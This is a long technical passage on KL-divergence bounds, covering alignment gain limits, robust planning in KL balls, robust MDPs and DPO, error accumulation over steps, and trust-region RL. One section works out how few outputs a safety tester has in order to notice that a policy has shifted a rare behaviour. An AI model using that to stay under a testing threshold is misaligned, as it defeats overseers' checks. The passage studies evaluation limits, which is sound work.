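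The condition concerns only the reference, so a developer can examine it before training, but cannot establish from a finite sample how the most extreme values behave. Mroueh also gives a version that measures σ² under the new policy and replaces KL(new‖reference) with KL(reference‖new). The smaller of the two limits applies, but σ under the new policy is unknown until that policy exists.

How close can training get to this limit? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain for a policy that maximises average reward r minus β times KL(new‖reference):

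gain = β ( KL(new‖reference) + KL(reference‖new) ).

By the Gibbs principle, the optimal policy is the reference tilted by e^(r/β), so its log-ratio to the reference is r/β minus a constant. Averaging this log-ratio under each policy and subtracting gives the formula. If the reward has a normal distribution with variance σ² under the reference, the KL divergences in both directions equal gain²/(2σ²), so the gain is exactly √(2σ² KL). The square-root bound is therefore achievable in this case, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as non-achievable. For other reward distributions it can be loose.

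Heavier tails weaken the guarantee. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives the general form, in which any other upper bound on the exponential term can replace λ²σ²/2. Mroueh applies it to "sub-gamma" rewards, whose tails may be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. The limit gains a term proportional to the KL and becomes √(2σ² KL) + s·KL, where s measures how heavy the tail is.

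Even heavier tails can leave the average loss with no upper bound. Suppose a loss is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x² under the reference, so its average there is 2. With 0.1 nats of KL(new‖reference), a policy can raise the probability of a loss above one million to at least 0.36%, which makes the average loss more than 3,600. If it instead raises the probability of a loss above one billion, the average can exceed 2.4 million. The average is unbounded under any KL budget above zero, even though a budget of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of each of these large losses low.

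### How many outputs an observer needs

A KL budget also limits how quickly anyone can notice that a policy has changed. Over n independent outputs, the total KL is n times the KL per output. The two error rates of the best test add up to 1 − TV, so reducing that sum to 0.1 requires a TV of 0.9 over all n outputs.

Pinsker's inequality requires a total KL of at least 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 nats for a total variation (TV) distance of 0.9. At 0.01 nats per output, the observer needs at least 162 outputs to reach that total. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality raises the minimum slightly, to 167 outputs. The tightest possible bound between TV and KL raises it to 231 outputs, because it requires 2.30 nats.

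All three numbers are minimums, and realistic changes take longer to detect. A fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time are about 0.01 nats apart, and telling them apart with the same error rates takes about 540 tosses. A policy that uses the same 0.01 nats on the one-in-a-million behaviour can raise its probability to about one in 640. The best test is then to wait for the behaviour to appear, and the observer needs about 1,500 outputs for the error rates to add up to 0.1.

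These calculations assume an observer who knows both policies exactly and can recognise the behaviour on sight. A safety tester who doesn't know what to look for will generally need more outputs. So a clean result from 100 test outputs is weak evidence that a policy hasn't moved by 0.01 nats, since even the ideal observer can't bring the sum of its error rates down to 0.1 with so few.

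## Robust decisions: planning for the worst case in a KL ball

A planner who distrusts her model of the world can treat it as the reference Q and consider every model P in a KL ball of radius ρ around Q. She then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over those models.

### The worst case as a search over one number

The ball contains infinitely many models, but a search over a single positive number λ finds the worst one. For a cost c,

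max over P in the ball of E_P[c] = min over λ of ( λρ + λ log E_Q[e^(c/λ)] ).

The right-hand side is the dual formula. To derive it, set f = c/λ in the Gibbs variational principle, which gives

E_P[c] ≤ λ KL(P‖Q) + λ log E_Q[e^(c/λ)]

for every P and every positive λ. Models in the ball have a KL of at most ρ, so λρ + λ log E_Q[e^(c/λ)] is an upper limit on their expected cost whatever λ is, and the smallest such limit is the most informative.

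Some model in the ball also attains this bound. The Gibbs inequality becomes an equality when the model is Q tilted by e^(c/λ), which gives higher-cost outcomes exponentially more weight. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the tilted model moves from Q towards certainty of the highest-cost outcome, and its KL from Q rises from 0 towards log(1/q), where q is the probability of that outcome under Q. If ρ is between these two values, some λ makes the KL exactly ρ, and the two sides of the formula are equal. If ρ is larger, the adversary can make the highest-cost outcome certain.

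The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the formula from a general duality theorem that covers many other divergences. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) takes a similar approach to economic decisions and recovers exponential tilting as the special case for KL.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to a corridor being clear, partly obstructed and blocked. The corresponding delays are 0, 4 and 10 seconds. For a radius of 0.05 nats, the best λ is about 9.7. Each extra second of delay raises an outcome's weight by a factor of about 1.11, so the adversary multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.51 and 2.81. After rescaling, they are 0.685, 0.194 and 0.120, and the average delay rises from 1.1 to 1.98 seconds.

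### What Pinsker's inequality costs the planner

Now let the cost be 1 if a machine fails and 0 otherwise, with a reference failure probability of 0.10 and the same radius of 0.05 nats. The dual formula reaches its minimum at λ ≈ 1.17, which gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.207. A planner could instead use Pinsker's inequality to replace the KL ball with a TV ball of radius √(0.05/2) = 0.158. That ball contains every model in the KL ball and many others, and its worst-case failure probability is 0.258.

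The extra 0.051 can change a decision. Suppose a failure costs $1 million and a backup that prevents it costs $230,000. The worst-case expected loss without the backup is $207,000 over the KL ball and $258,000 over the TV ball. A planner who relies on Pinsker buys the backup, even though it costs more than the expected loss under every model she considers plausible. The gap is much wider for rare failures, as it was for the one-in-a-million loss of $1 billion.

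The worst case is easier to compute in the TV ball, since sorting the outcomes by cost is enough to find it. For this reason, Iyengar (2002) proposes the TV ball in *Robust dynamic programming* as an outer approximation to the KL ball. He sets its radius using the constant for KL in bits, but the rest of the paper uses nats. With KL in nats, the radius has to be about 20% larger for the TV ball to contain the whole KL ball.

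Iyengar also analyses a chi-squared ball of the same radius. It lies inside the KL ball, because KL never exceeds χ², and it would cap the failure probability at 0.167. The resulting plan would be less conservative, but the smaller ball excludes some of the models the planner meant to guard against.

### Hansen and Sargent's robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied this approach to policymakers who distrust their own models of the economy. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, set out two versions of the problem. In the constraint form, the planner maximises expected utility while an adversary minimises it by choosing any model whose KL divergence from the reference stays within a budget. In the penalty form there is no budget. The adversary may choose any model but pays a price θ for each nat, so the planner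 solves

max over plans, min over P, of ( E_P[utility] + θ KL(P‖Q) ).

The penalty θ is the λ of the dual formula. With a penalty of about 9.7 seconds of delay per nat, an adversary in the corridor would choose a model with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the reference, the same worst-case model as under a fixed budget of 0.05 nats. A low θ therefore corresponds to a large ball and a cautious planner. For a given plan, the Gibbs principle turns the inner minimum into −θ log E_Q[e^(−utility/θ)], which is also the objective of someone who trusts the reference model completely but is more averse to risk.

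Hansen and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, the two forms lead to the same behaviour. In a Bayesian reading, the robust plan is the best plan for somebody who simply believes a particular distorted model. Hansen and colleagues value the equivalence because some versions are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret.

When decisions unfold over time, the constraint form requires an extra state variable. In the continuous-time model, the adversary adds a drift h to the random shocks that hit the economy, with a penalty of θ|h|²/2 per unit of time. In the constraint form, the planner must also track how much of the allowed KL divergence the adversary has left. The penalty form doesn't require this because θ stays fixed.

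### Choosing the radius

Hansen and colleagues want the ball to hold models that are difficult to tell apart from the reference with the available data. To keep the amount of robustness plausible, Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection error probabilities, which measure how often the best statistical test would confuse the worst-case model with the reference. If the test would almost never err, the radius is too large, because the planner would probably have noticed by now if the worst-case model were true.

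With even prior odds, the best test between the two models is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the distance between their predictions for the whole data set. Twenty independent observations with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats each total 1 nat, so by Pinsker's inequality the error probability is at least 14.6%. For the machine, with failure probabilities of 0.10 and 0.207, the actual error probability is about 25%, so a sensible planner could still worry about the worse model. After 100 observations it is about 7%. She has to compute that figure directly, because the total divergence is then 5 nats and Pinsker's inequality is vacuous.

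Iyengar sets the radius with a confidence region instead. If the planner has n observations of a process with m possible outcomes, then 2n KL(true‖estimate) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% region, the planner divides the distribution's 95th percentile by 2n. With two outcomes the percentile is 3.84, so a radius of 0.05 nats corresponds to about 38 observations. With 100 outcomes the percentile is 123, and the same radius requires about 1,230 observations. This method accounts only for sampling error, so a planner who expects the world to change after collecting the data needs a larger ball.

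### Robust Markov decision processes

At each step of a Markov decision process, the planner takes an action a in the current state s, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′. The planner usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, put a KL ball around the estimated next-state distribution for each state and action. Iyengar studied the same balls and identified the assumption that makes the problem solvable.

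That assumption is rectangularity. The adversary chooses a distribution from each ball separately, and its choice at one state or time never restricts its choices at another. The best worst-case value V(s) then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ min over P in the ball for (s, a) of E_P[V(s′)] ),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An algorithm called robust value iteration solves it:

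1. Start with any guess for the value of every state.
2. For each state and action, find the lowest expected next value over the ball. The dual formula, with −V as the cost, reduces this to a search over λ.
3. Multiply that value by γ, add the immediate reward, and record the best action's total as the state's new value.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. The policy then takes the best action from step 3 in every state.

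Iyengar tried the method on randomly generated problems in which the planner decides when to stop a process. With 95% confidence regions, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated model was correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He calls these experiments preliminary, and his own adversary defined the worst case.

Nilim and El Ghaoui say robustness adds almost no computing time, because in theory the search over λ adds only a logarithmic factor. But in Iyengar's tests, which used the chi-squared ball, robust value iteration took just under twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000, although he had not optimised the code.

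Rectangularity can give the adversary absurd powers. Iyengar adapts an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A rectangular adversary can use a different urn at each stage. If the first has no green balls and the second has no blue ones, red is certain. If the first has no blue balls and the second has no green ones, the probability of red falls to one in nine. The worst-case analysis therefore ignores the planner's knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

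A milder version of the problem arises when a process returns to the same state many times, because the adversary can change the probabilities at every visit even if the true ones are fixed. Iyengar proves that this freedom doesn't change the worst-case value of a stationary policy, one that always acts the same way in the same state. His result doesn't help with the urn, where the same unknown number links two different states.

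### How much data the different balls require

A planner who learns the reference from samples also needs enough of them to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove the tightest known bounds for KL balls and collect the best ones for others. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning then needs a number of samples proportional to

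(number of states) × (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy.

The table evaluates their formulas at a discount factor of 0.99 and a smallest positive transition probability, p_min, of 0.001. It omits constant and logarithmic factors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| Ball | Radius | Samples needed, as a multiple of ordinary reinforcement learning |
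|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 nats | Between 5 and 250 |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | Between 6 and 23 |
| TV | 0.158 | 0.06 |

Each range runs from the proven lower bound to the proven upper bound. The KL range is wide, but the best earlier upper bound would have been 100,000. Rare transitions make the KL case difficult. A KL adversary can make a bad transition much more likely when the reference makes it only one time in a thousand, so the planner needs a good estimate of its probability under the reference.

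The data requirement changes when ρ is very small or very large. Wang and colleagues show that when ρ is below both p_min and (1 − γ)², planning with a KL ball needs no more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, up to logarithmic factors. Once ρ reaches log(1/p_min), or 6.9 nats here, the adversary can always force the worst possible next state. The planner then only has to learn which next states are possible, and the requirement falls to (number of states) × (number of actions) / p_min. Wang and colleagues take this last result from a 2025 paper by Deng, Khan and Zou.

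Planning with a TV ball takes less data than planning with no ball. The TV ball's adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability 0.158 at every step, whatever the planner does. This brings the worst-case values of the states closer together, which makes them easier to estimate. So replacing a KL ball with Pinsker's TV ball leads to an overcautious plan that is much easier to learn. The multiples aren't directly comparable, however, because the shortfall ε refers to a different worst case for each ball.

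### Outcomes that the reference rules out

The main objection to KL balls is that, however large the radius, they exclude every model in which an event can happen that the reference gives zero probability. Even when Wang and colleagues' adversary can force the worst next state, it can only choose among states that the reference allows. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, a finite KL lets the adversary change the drift of the economy but not its volatility, so the ball doesn't protect a planner who has underestimated volatility.

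Confidence regions have the same weakness. Suppose a machine fails once in a thousand uses and the planner has watched 38 of them. There is a 96% chance that she has seen no failures, in which case her estimated failure probability is zero and KL(true‖estimate) is infinite. Her supposed 95% region then excludes the truth. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable here because it requires every outcome to have appeared several times.

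Hansen and colleagues defend excluding models that allow events the reference treats as impossible. They only want models that are hard to distinguish from the reference, and one such event would be enough to tell the two apart. This defence is reasonable for an economist with a long record of small shocks, but it is much weaker if the first such event is the disaster that the planner wanted to avoid.

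One remedy is to smooth the reference so that no listed outcome has zero probability, though this can't help with outcomes that nobody thought to list. Nilim and El Ghaoui let the planner include prior knowledge as imaginary observations added to the real counts. If she adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to her 38 successes, the reference failure probability becomes 2.5%, and it can rise to 8.8% within 0.05 nats. If she adds a hundredth of an observation to each, the worst case is 1.6%. The amount she adds is partly arbitrary, but here a hundredfold change in it changes the worst case by a factor of only five or six.

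A planner can also reverse the divergence. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood regions limit KL(estimate‖true), which stays finite when the true distribution includes outcomes absent from the data. With a limit of 0.05 nats, an unseen failure can have a probability of up to 4.9%.

Wasserstein distance is a more radical alternative. It measures the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. If the longest delay in the data is 10 seconds, a Wasserstein ball includes models with delays of 11 seconds, because moving probability by one second takes little work. The planner has to define a distance between any two outcomes, which is easy for delays but hard for many other things. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) combines the two approaches by limiting a weighted sum of transport cost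 and KL(P‖Q), to make plans less cautious about rare extremes. But any positive weight on the KL term brings back the original restriction, because the sum is infinite for any model that allows an outcome with zero probability under the reference.

Pinsker's TV ball has no such restriction. At a radius of 0.158, it lets any outcome gain up to 15.8 percentage points, so some of its extra caution guards against shifts that the KL ball excludes.

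### Robust preference training for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The loss on a pair is low if training has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed starting model. But the people who use the model may differ from those who supplied the preferences.

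*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposed a distributionally robust form of DPO, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defined versions with KL and Wasserstein balls. In the KL version, KLDPO, the policy is trained to minimise its worst average loss over all data distributions in a KL ball around the preference data. The radius limits how much the population of prompts and preferences may differ from the sample. DPO separately controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

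In the dual formula, the adversary weights each pair by e^(loss/λ), so with λ = 1 a pair with a loss of 2 counts about 4.5 times as much as a pair with a loss of 0.5. This helps if the high-loss pairs come from a minority whose preferences the model has learned poorly. But a well-trained model will also have a high loss on pairs whose labels are reversed, and giving those more weight does harm. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO, along with lower average performance as a result of its caution.

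Reweighting also can't represent people who are missing from the data. If no speaker of some language contributed a pair, every distribution in the KL ball gives that language zero weight. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that move weight from existing pairs to unseen ones nearby, but as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* points out, the measured distance between texts may not match what people regard as similar.

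## How small differences per step add up

The inequalities so far compare two distributions over a single outcome, but a policy acts many times. Suppose that at each step a new policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that the reference would never take. Over 100 steps, the chance that it takes at least one such action is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A single deviation can have lasting effects because it changes later situations. If the delivery robot turns at a junction where it used to go forward, it enters a different corridor, perhaps one where it has little experience. A language model that produces one unusual token must continue from text that the reference would rarely have produced. A limit on the distance per step is therefore useful only with a rule for adding up the distances, and KL and TV follow different rules.

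### Adding up KL and TV

KL follows the chain rule, so the divergence over a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step:

KL(P‖Q) over the sequence = Σ E_{h~P}[ KL(P(·|h) ‖ Q(·|h)) ].

Here h is the history, everything that has happened before a step, and it is drawn from P. To prove the rule, we factor the probability of a sequence into the probability of each action given the history and the probability of each response from the environment. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy took it, so its factors cancel in the ratio P/Q. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum of one log-ratio per step. Given the history, the average of a step's log-ratio under P is the KL divergence at that step. Averaging over histories drawn from P then gives the formula.

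For TV there is only an upper bound:

TV(P, Q) over the sequence ≤ Σ E_{h~P}[ TV(P(·|h), Q(·|h)) ].

The usual proof relies on coupling, which means drawing from two distributions jointly so that the draws match as often as possible. For the delivery robot, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.50 for going forward, 0.15 for turning and 0.05 for stopping, which add up to 0.70. Two robots, one following each policy, can therefore take the same action 70% of the time, chosen in proportion to those smaller probabilities. The other 30% of the time, the reference robot goes forward while the new one turns or stops with equal chance. Each robot still matches its own policy's action probabilities exactly, and the two disagree with probability 0.30, which is the TV.

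Suppose both robots start in the same place, their actions are coupled at every step, and chance events in the surroundings are the same for both. They share a single history until they first disagree, and the probability that this happens at a given step is at most the expected TV at that step. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore at most the sum of the expected TVs over all steps. An event can happen to one robot and not the other only if they have disagreed, so the TV between their sequences is at most the probability that they ever disagree. Li and colleagues prove the same rule by induction on the number of steps.

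If the total variation distance (TV) between the two policies is at most α at every step, the probability that their coupled trajectories diverge within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)^n. This formula gives the 63%. The simpler bound nα is close to it when nα is small.

### Linear and square-root growth

Li and colleagues use an example for long language-model responses in which the KL divergence between a new policy and its reference is 10⁻⁴ nats at each of 4,096 steps. There are two ways to bound the total variation (TV) distance over the whole sequence.

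One way to bound the total variation (TV) distance over 4,096 steps is to apply Pinsker's inequality at each step and add the results. If the KL divergence per step is at most 10⁻⁴, the TV distance per step is at most √(10⁻⁴/2) ≈ 0.00707, and the total is at most about 29. This bound is vacuous because TV distance cannot exceed 1, a value the bound already passes after 142 steps.

The other way is to add the per-step KLs first and apply Pinsker's inequality once. The total is 0.4096 nats, so the TV is at most √(0.4096/2) ≈ 0.45. This bound reaches 1 only after 20,000 steps.

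The bounds differ by a factor of 64, the square root of the number of steps. Doubling the sequence length doubles the sum of the per-step bounds but multiplies the bound from the total KL by only 1.41. Both bounds use the same assumptions, so converting to TV at each step must lose useful information.

A TV of 0.01 per step can come from very different changes. In the table, one policy changes a fair coin to land heads 51% of the time. The other, from the opening example, has a 1% chance of taking an action that the reference never takes.

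| Over 100 steps | Coin moves from 50% to 51% heads | 1% chance of a new action |
|---|---|---|
| TV per step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL(reference‖new) per step, in nats | 0.0002 | 0.01005 |
| Sum of per-step TVs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pinsker's bound from the summed KL | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| True TV of the sequences | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The biased coin produces one extra head per 100 tosses on average, but the number of heads in 100 fair tosses typically varies by about five either way. Over n tosses, the expected surplus is proportional to n and the random variation to √n, so the ratio of surplus to variation grows only in proportion to √n. By contrast, a single occurrence of the new action is enough to identify the new policy.

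Both changes have the same per-step TV, but the KL is 50 times larger for the new action. A rule that adds TVs can't distinguish the two changes, so it has to allow for the new action in either case. In the 4,096-step example, a TV of 0.00707 made up entirely of actions the reference never takes would give a KL of about 0.0071 nats per step, 71 times the limit. Adding the per-step KLs before converting to TV preserves this difference.

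The TV rule can still give the tighter bound over short sequences. For the new action over 10 steps, the sum of the TVs is 0.10, Pinsker's bound is 0.22 and the true TV is 0.096. Li and colleagues put the crossover at KL/(2 TV²) steps, using the per-step values, which is about 50 steps for the new action and one step for the coin. Both bounds always hold, so anyone who can measure both distances can use the smaller bound.

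### Predicting the return of a new policy

In reinforcement learning, we want to predict whether a new policy π′ will earn more reward than the old policy π, using only data from π. The return J(π) is the expected total reward under π, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the return is roughly a sum over the next 100 steps.

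Three more quantities describe the old policy:

- V(s) is its expected return from state s onwards.
- A(s, a), the advantage of action a in state s, is the expected return from taking a and following π afterwards, minus V(s). Averaged over the actions that π takes in a state, the advantage is zero.
- d(s), its state distribution, is the share of discounted time that it spends in state s, or (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s at step t).

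Write d′ for the state distribution of the new policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact formula for the change in return, the performance difference identity:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_{s~d′, a~π′}[ A(s, a) ].

To prove it, we add up the old policy's discounted advantages along the new policy's path. At each step, the advantage is, on average, the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the sum, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's total discounted reward minus the old policy's value at the start, which is J(π′) − J(π).

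The formula requires d′, the states that the new policy will visit, and the learner has no data from that policy. The surrogate objective uses the old state distribution instead:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_{s~d, a~π′}[ A(s, a) ].

The learner can estimate this from old data by weighting each recorded action by its probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. When the policies are identical, L equals J and has the same slope, so a small enough change that raises L also raises J. But we can't tell from the slope how small the change must be.

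Suppose the robot passes two junctions and always goes forward at both. Turning at exactly one of them saves a minute, while turning at both leads to a dead end and costs 10 minutes. Ignoring discounting, let the new policy turn with probability α at each junction. The surrogate predicts a saving of 2α minutes, because in the old data the robot always reaches the second junction after going forward at the first. The true saving is

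2α(1 − α) − 10α² = 2α − 12α².

At α = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a saving of 0.020 minutes, and the actual saving is 0.019. At α = 0.1, it predicts 0.20, and the actual saving is 0.08. At α = 0.2, it predicts 0.40, but the policy actually loses 0.08 minutes. The error comes entirely from cases where the robot deviates twice, which have probability α². Schulman and colleagues explain the error in the same way for the general case.

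### Mixture policies

Kakade and Langford derived the earliest of the three bounds on this error. They were worried about greedy updates, which switch to whatever actions look best and can make a policy much worse when the estimates are inaccurate. They proposed moving only part of the way towards a greedy policy g:

π′ = (1 − α)π + αg.

At each step, π′ independently follows g with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If it hasn't followed g before step t, its state at step t has the same distribution as under the old policy. The probability that it has followed g at least once before step t is 1 − (1 − α)^t.

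Let ε_g be the largest average advantage of g in any state, ignoring its sign. The average advantage of π′ in a state is then at most αε_g in size, since the part of the mixture that follows π contributes nothing. Once π′ has followed g, this average may differ between the new and old state distributions by up to 2αε_g. Multiplying by the probability at each step, discounting and adding gives a total error of at most 2αε_g Σ γ^t (1 − (1 − α)^t), and so

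J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε_g α² / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

Kakade and Langford say that a two-state example attains this bound for every α, although they don't give the example.

The predicted gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty roughly in proportion to α², so a small enough step towards a policy with a positive average advantage always helps. However, the steps guaranteed to help can be tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and returns and advantages are multiplied by 1 − γ so that returns also lie in this range. If g's advantage is 0.1 when averaged over the states the old policy visits, and γ is 0.99, Kakade and Langford's formula gives α = 0.00025, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125.

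Mixtures are also awkward to use because each update adds another policy, and averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally produce a network that averages their action probabilities.

### Any pair of policies

Schulman and colleagues removed the need for a mixture in 2015 by replacing the coin with a coupling. Let α now be the largest TV between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage of any action in any state, again ignoring the sign. Their Theorem 1 is

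J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

1. Couple the policies so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so the new policy's average advantage comes only from disagreements. Each disagreement swaps one action for another, and their advantages differ by at most 2ε. The average advantage of π′ in any state is therefore at most 2αε in size.
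2. If the policies haven't disagreed before step t, they are in the same state, so replacing one state distribution with the other causes no error. The probability of an earlier disagreement is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, and the error is then at most twice 2αε, or 4αε.
3. Discount and add over all steps. The sum is the same as for mixtures, with 4αε in place of 2αε_g, and comes to 4εγα² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))). Replacing the last factor in the denominator with the smaller 1 − γ gives the theorem.

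The penalty contains α² because the surrogate is wrong only if the policies disagree early enough to change the state and then disagree again. It contains 1/(1 − γ)² because errors accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the policies have up to about 1/(1 − γ) chances to deviate before each of those steps.

If a learner knows the advantages exactly, maximising the right-hand side never makes its policy worse. The right-hand side equals J(π) at the old policy, so its maximum is at least J(π), and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum.

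But the theorem can guarantee an improvement only when the policies are very close. The first step of the proof shows that the surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ). The penalty is smaller than this bound only when α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about half a percentage point at γ = 0.99. If the policies differ by more than that in even one state, the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement, however good the new policy is.

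Schulman and colleagues used the inequality TV² ≤ KL to state the result in terms of KL, replacing α² with the largest KL divergence in any state. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is then 39,600ε per nat. Pinsker's inequality would have halved it to 19,800ε. Even with Pinsker's inequality, ensuring that α stays below half a percentage point requires a KL limit of about 0.00005 nats in every state, and the weaker inequality requires half that. They acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, and their practical algorithm uses a fixed KL limit instead.

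### An average in place of the worst state

A single unusual state can determine α, even if the old policy hardly ever visits it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced this maximum with the average TV over the states that the old policy visits:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε′ / (1 − γ)² × E_{s~d}[ TV(s) ].

TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in state s, and ε′ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

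The proof needs a limit on D, the TV between the state distributions d and d′. Achiam and colleagues derive one with matrices, but there is a shorter way. A state drawn from d is a starting state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise it is the state one step after another draw from d. The same holds for d′ and the new policy. The starting states are the same for both, so any difference must come from the other case, which has probability γ. There, the distributions can differ because the previous states did, which contributes at most D, or because the policies chose different actions, which contributes at most the average TV. So

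D ≤ γ ( D + E_{s~d}[TV(s)] ), which gives D ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × E_{s~d}[TV(s)].

The surrogate's error is at most 2ε′D/(1 − γ), and substituting the limit on D gives the bound.

The average makes the connection to KL more practical. Pinsker's inequality holds in each state, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so

E_{s~d}[ TV(s) ] ≤ √( E_{s~d}[KL(s)] / 2 ).

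A learner can estimate the average KL from states in its own data, but it can't check the maximum, which includes states it has never seen. A state the old policy never visits adds nothing to the average, however differently the new policy behaves there. The bound still holds because the new policy can reach such a state only by first deviating in a state the old policy does visit.

The penalty in Theorem 1 is quadratic in the worst state's TV, while this one is linear in the average TV. Although quadratic penalties are normally better for small changes, this penalty is never larger than the one in Theorem 1, because ε′ also shrinks as the policies get closer. Specifically, ε′ is at most 2αε, so this penalty is at most 4εγα/(1 − γ)² times the average TV.

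The difference can be large when the policies disagree mainly where the choice of action doesn't matter. Suppose the robot spends 0.1% of its time in an open hall where passing on the left is as good as passing on the right. The new policy changes its action probabilities there by a TV of 0.5, and by 0.001 in every other state. With γ = 0.99, Theorem 1 gives a penalty of 9,900ε, because it combines the largest TV with the largest advantage even when they occur in different states. Achiam and colleagues' bound gives a penalty of at most 0.06ε. The surrogate could predict a gain of up to 0.2ε, which is larger than that penalty, so their bound can certify an improvement.

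If the choice in the hall does matter, ε′ could be as large as ε. The penalty could then reach about 30ε, while the predicted gain is at most 0.3ε. So the worst state still affects the average bound through ε′. A learner usually can't measure ε′ and may replace it with a fixed number such as ε, which hides this dependence. The penalty is then linear in the average TV, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 99 times the largest gain the surrogate could predict, however small the step. With this substitution, the bound can limit the damage from an update but can't certify an improvement.

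### Several updates in a row

The chain rule adds KL over the steps of a sequence, but over successive updates of a policy, the total KL can exceed the sum. Suppose the robot draws its steering angle from a normal distribution, and each update shifts the mean in the same direction, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats between consecutive policies. The KL divergence between two such distributions is proportional to the square of the distance between their means, so after ten updates the policy is 1 nat from where it started, not 0.1. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so it is safe to apply Pinsker's inequality to each update and add the results, which gives an upper bound of 0.71. Here, applying Pinsker's inequality to the final 1 nat gives the same bound.

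*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in teams of language models that take turns writing in a shared conversation. Developers often train the models one after another. To save computation, they may record conversations once at the start and train every model on them. But by the time the last model trains, updates to all the others have changed the conversations it will face.

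Xie and colleagues use an average-KL form of the improvement bound and limit each model's update to δ nats. With fresh conversations, each update adds a penalty proportional to √δ. With the old recordings, each update also adds another penalty of the same size for every model updated before it. Five models therefore incur 15 of these penalties instead of 5, and the total grows with the square of the number of models instead of linearly.

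Xie and colleagues address this by recording new conversations after every update and limiting KL(old‖new). The chain rule expresses this divergence as an average over text from the old policy, so the new recordings are enough to estimate it. They report an average improvement of 7.1% over single-model and sequential training in tests on mathematical and logical reasoning. That comparison covers their whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding old data.

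## Trust-region algorithms: TRPO, CPO and PPO

At γ = 0.99, the theoretical penalty is 39,600ε per nat, where ε is the largest advantage, and a learner that applied it would hardly change its policy. If the KL divergence in the worst state exceeds 0.000013 nats, the penalty is larger than any possible gain in the surrogate, so the learner does better to keep its old policy.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) all take much larger steps, and each gives up part of the guarantee to do so.

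### From a penalty to a cap

Schulman and colleagues obtained TRPO by replacing the penalty with a cap, so that the learner maximises the surrogate among policies whose KL(old‖new) is at most δ. A smaller penalty would also have allowed larger steps, but they found it hard to choose a coefficient that worked reliably. They capped the average KL over the states the old policy visits rather than the KL in the worst state. TRPO also estimates advantages from samples, whereas the theory assumes the learner knows them exactly.

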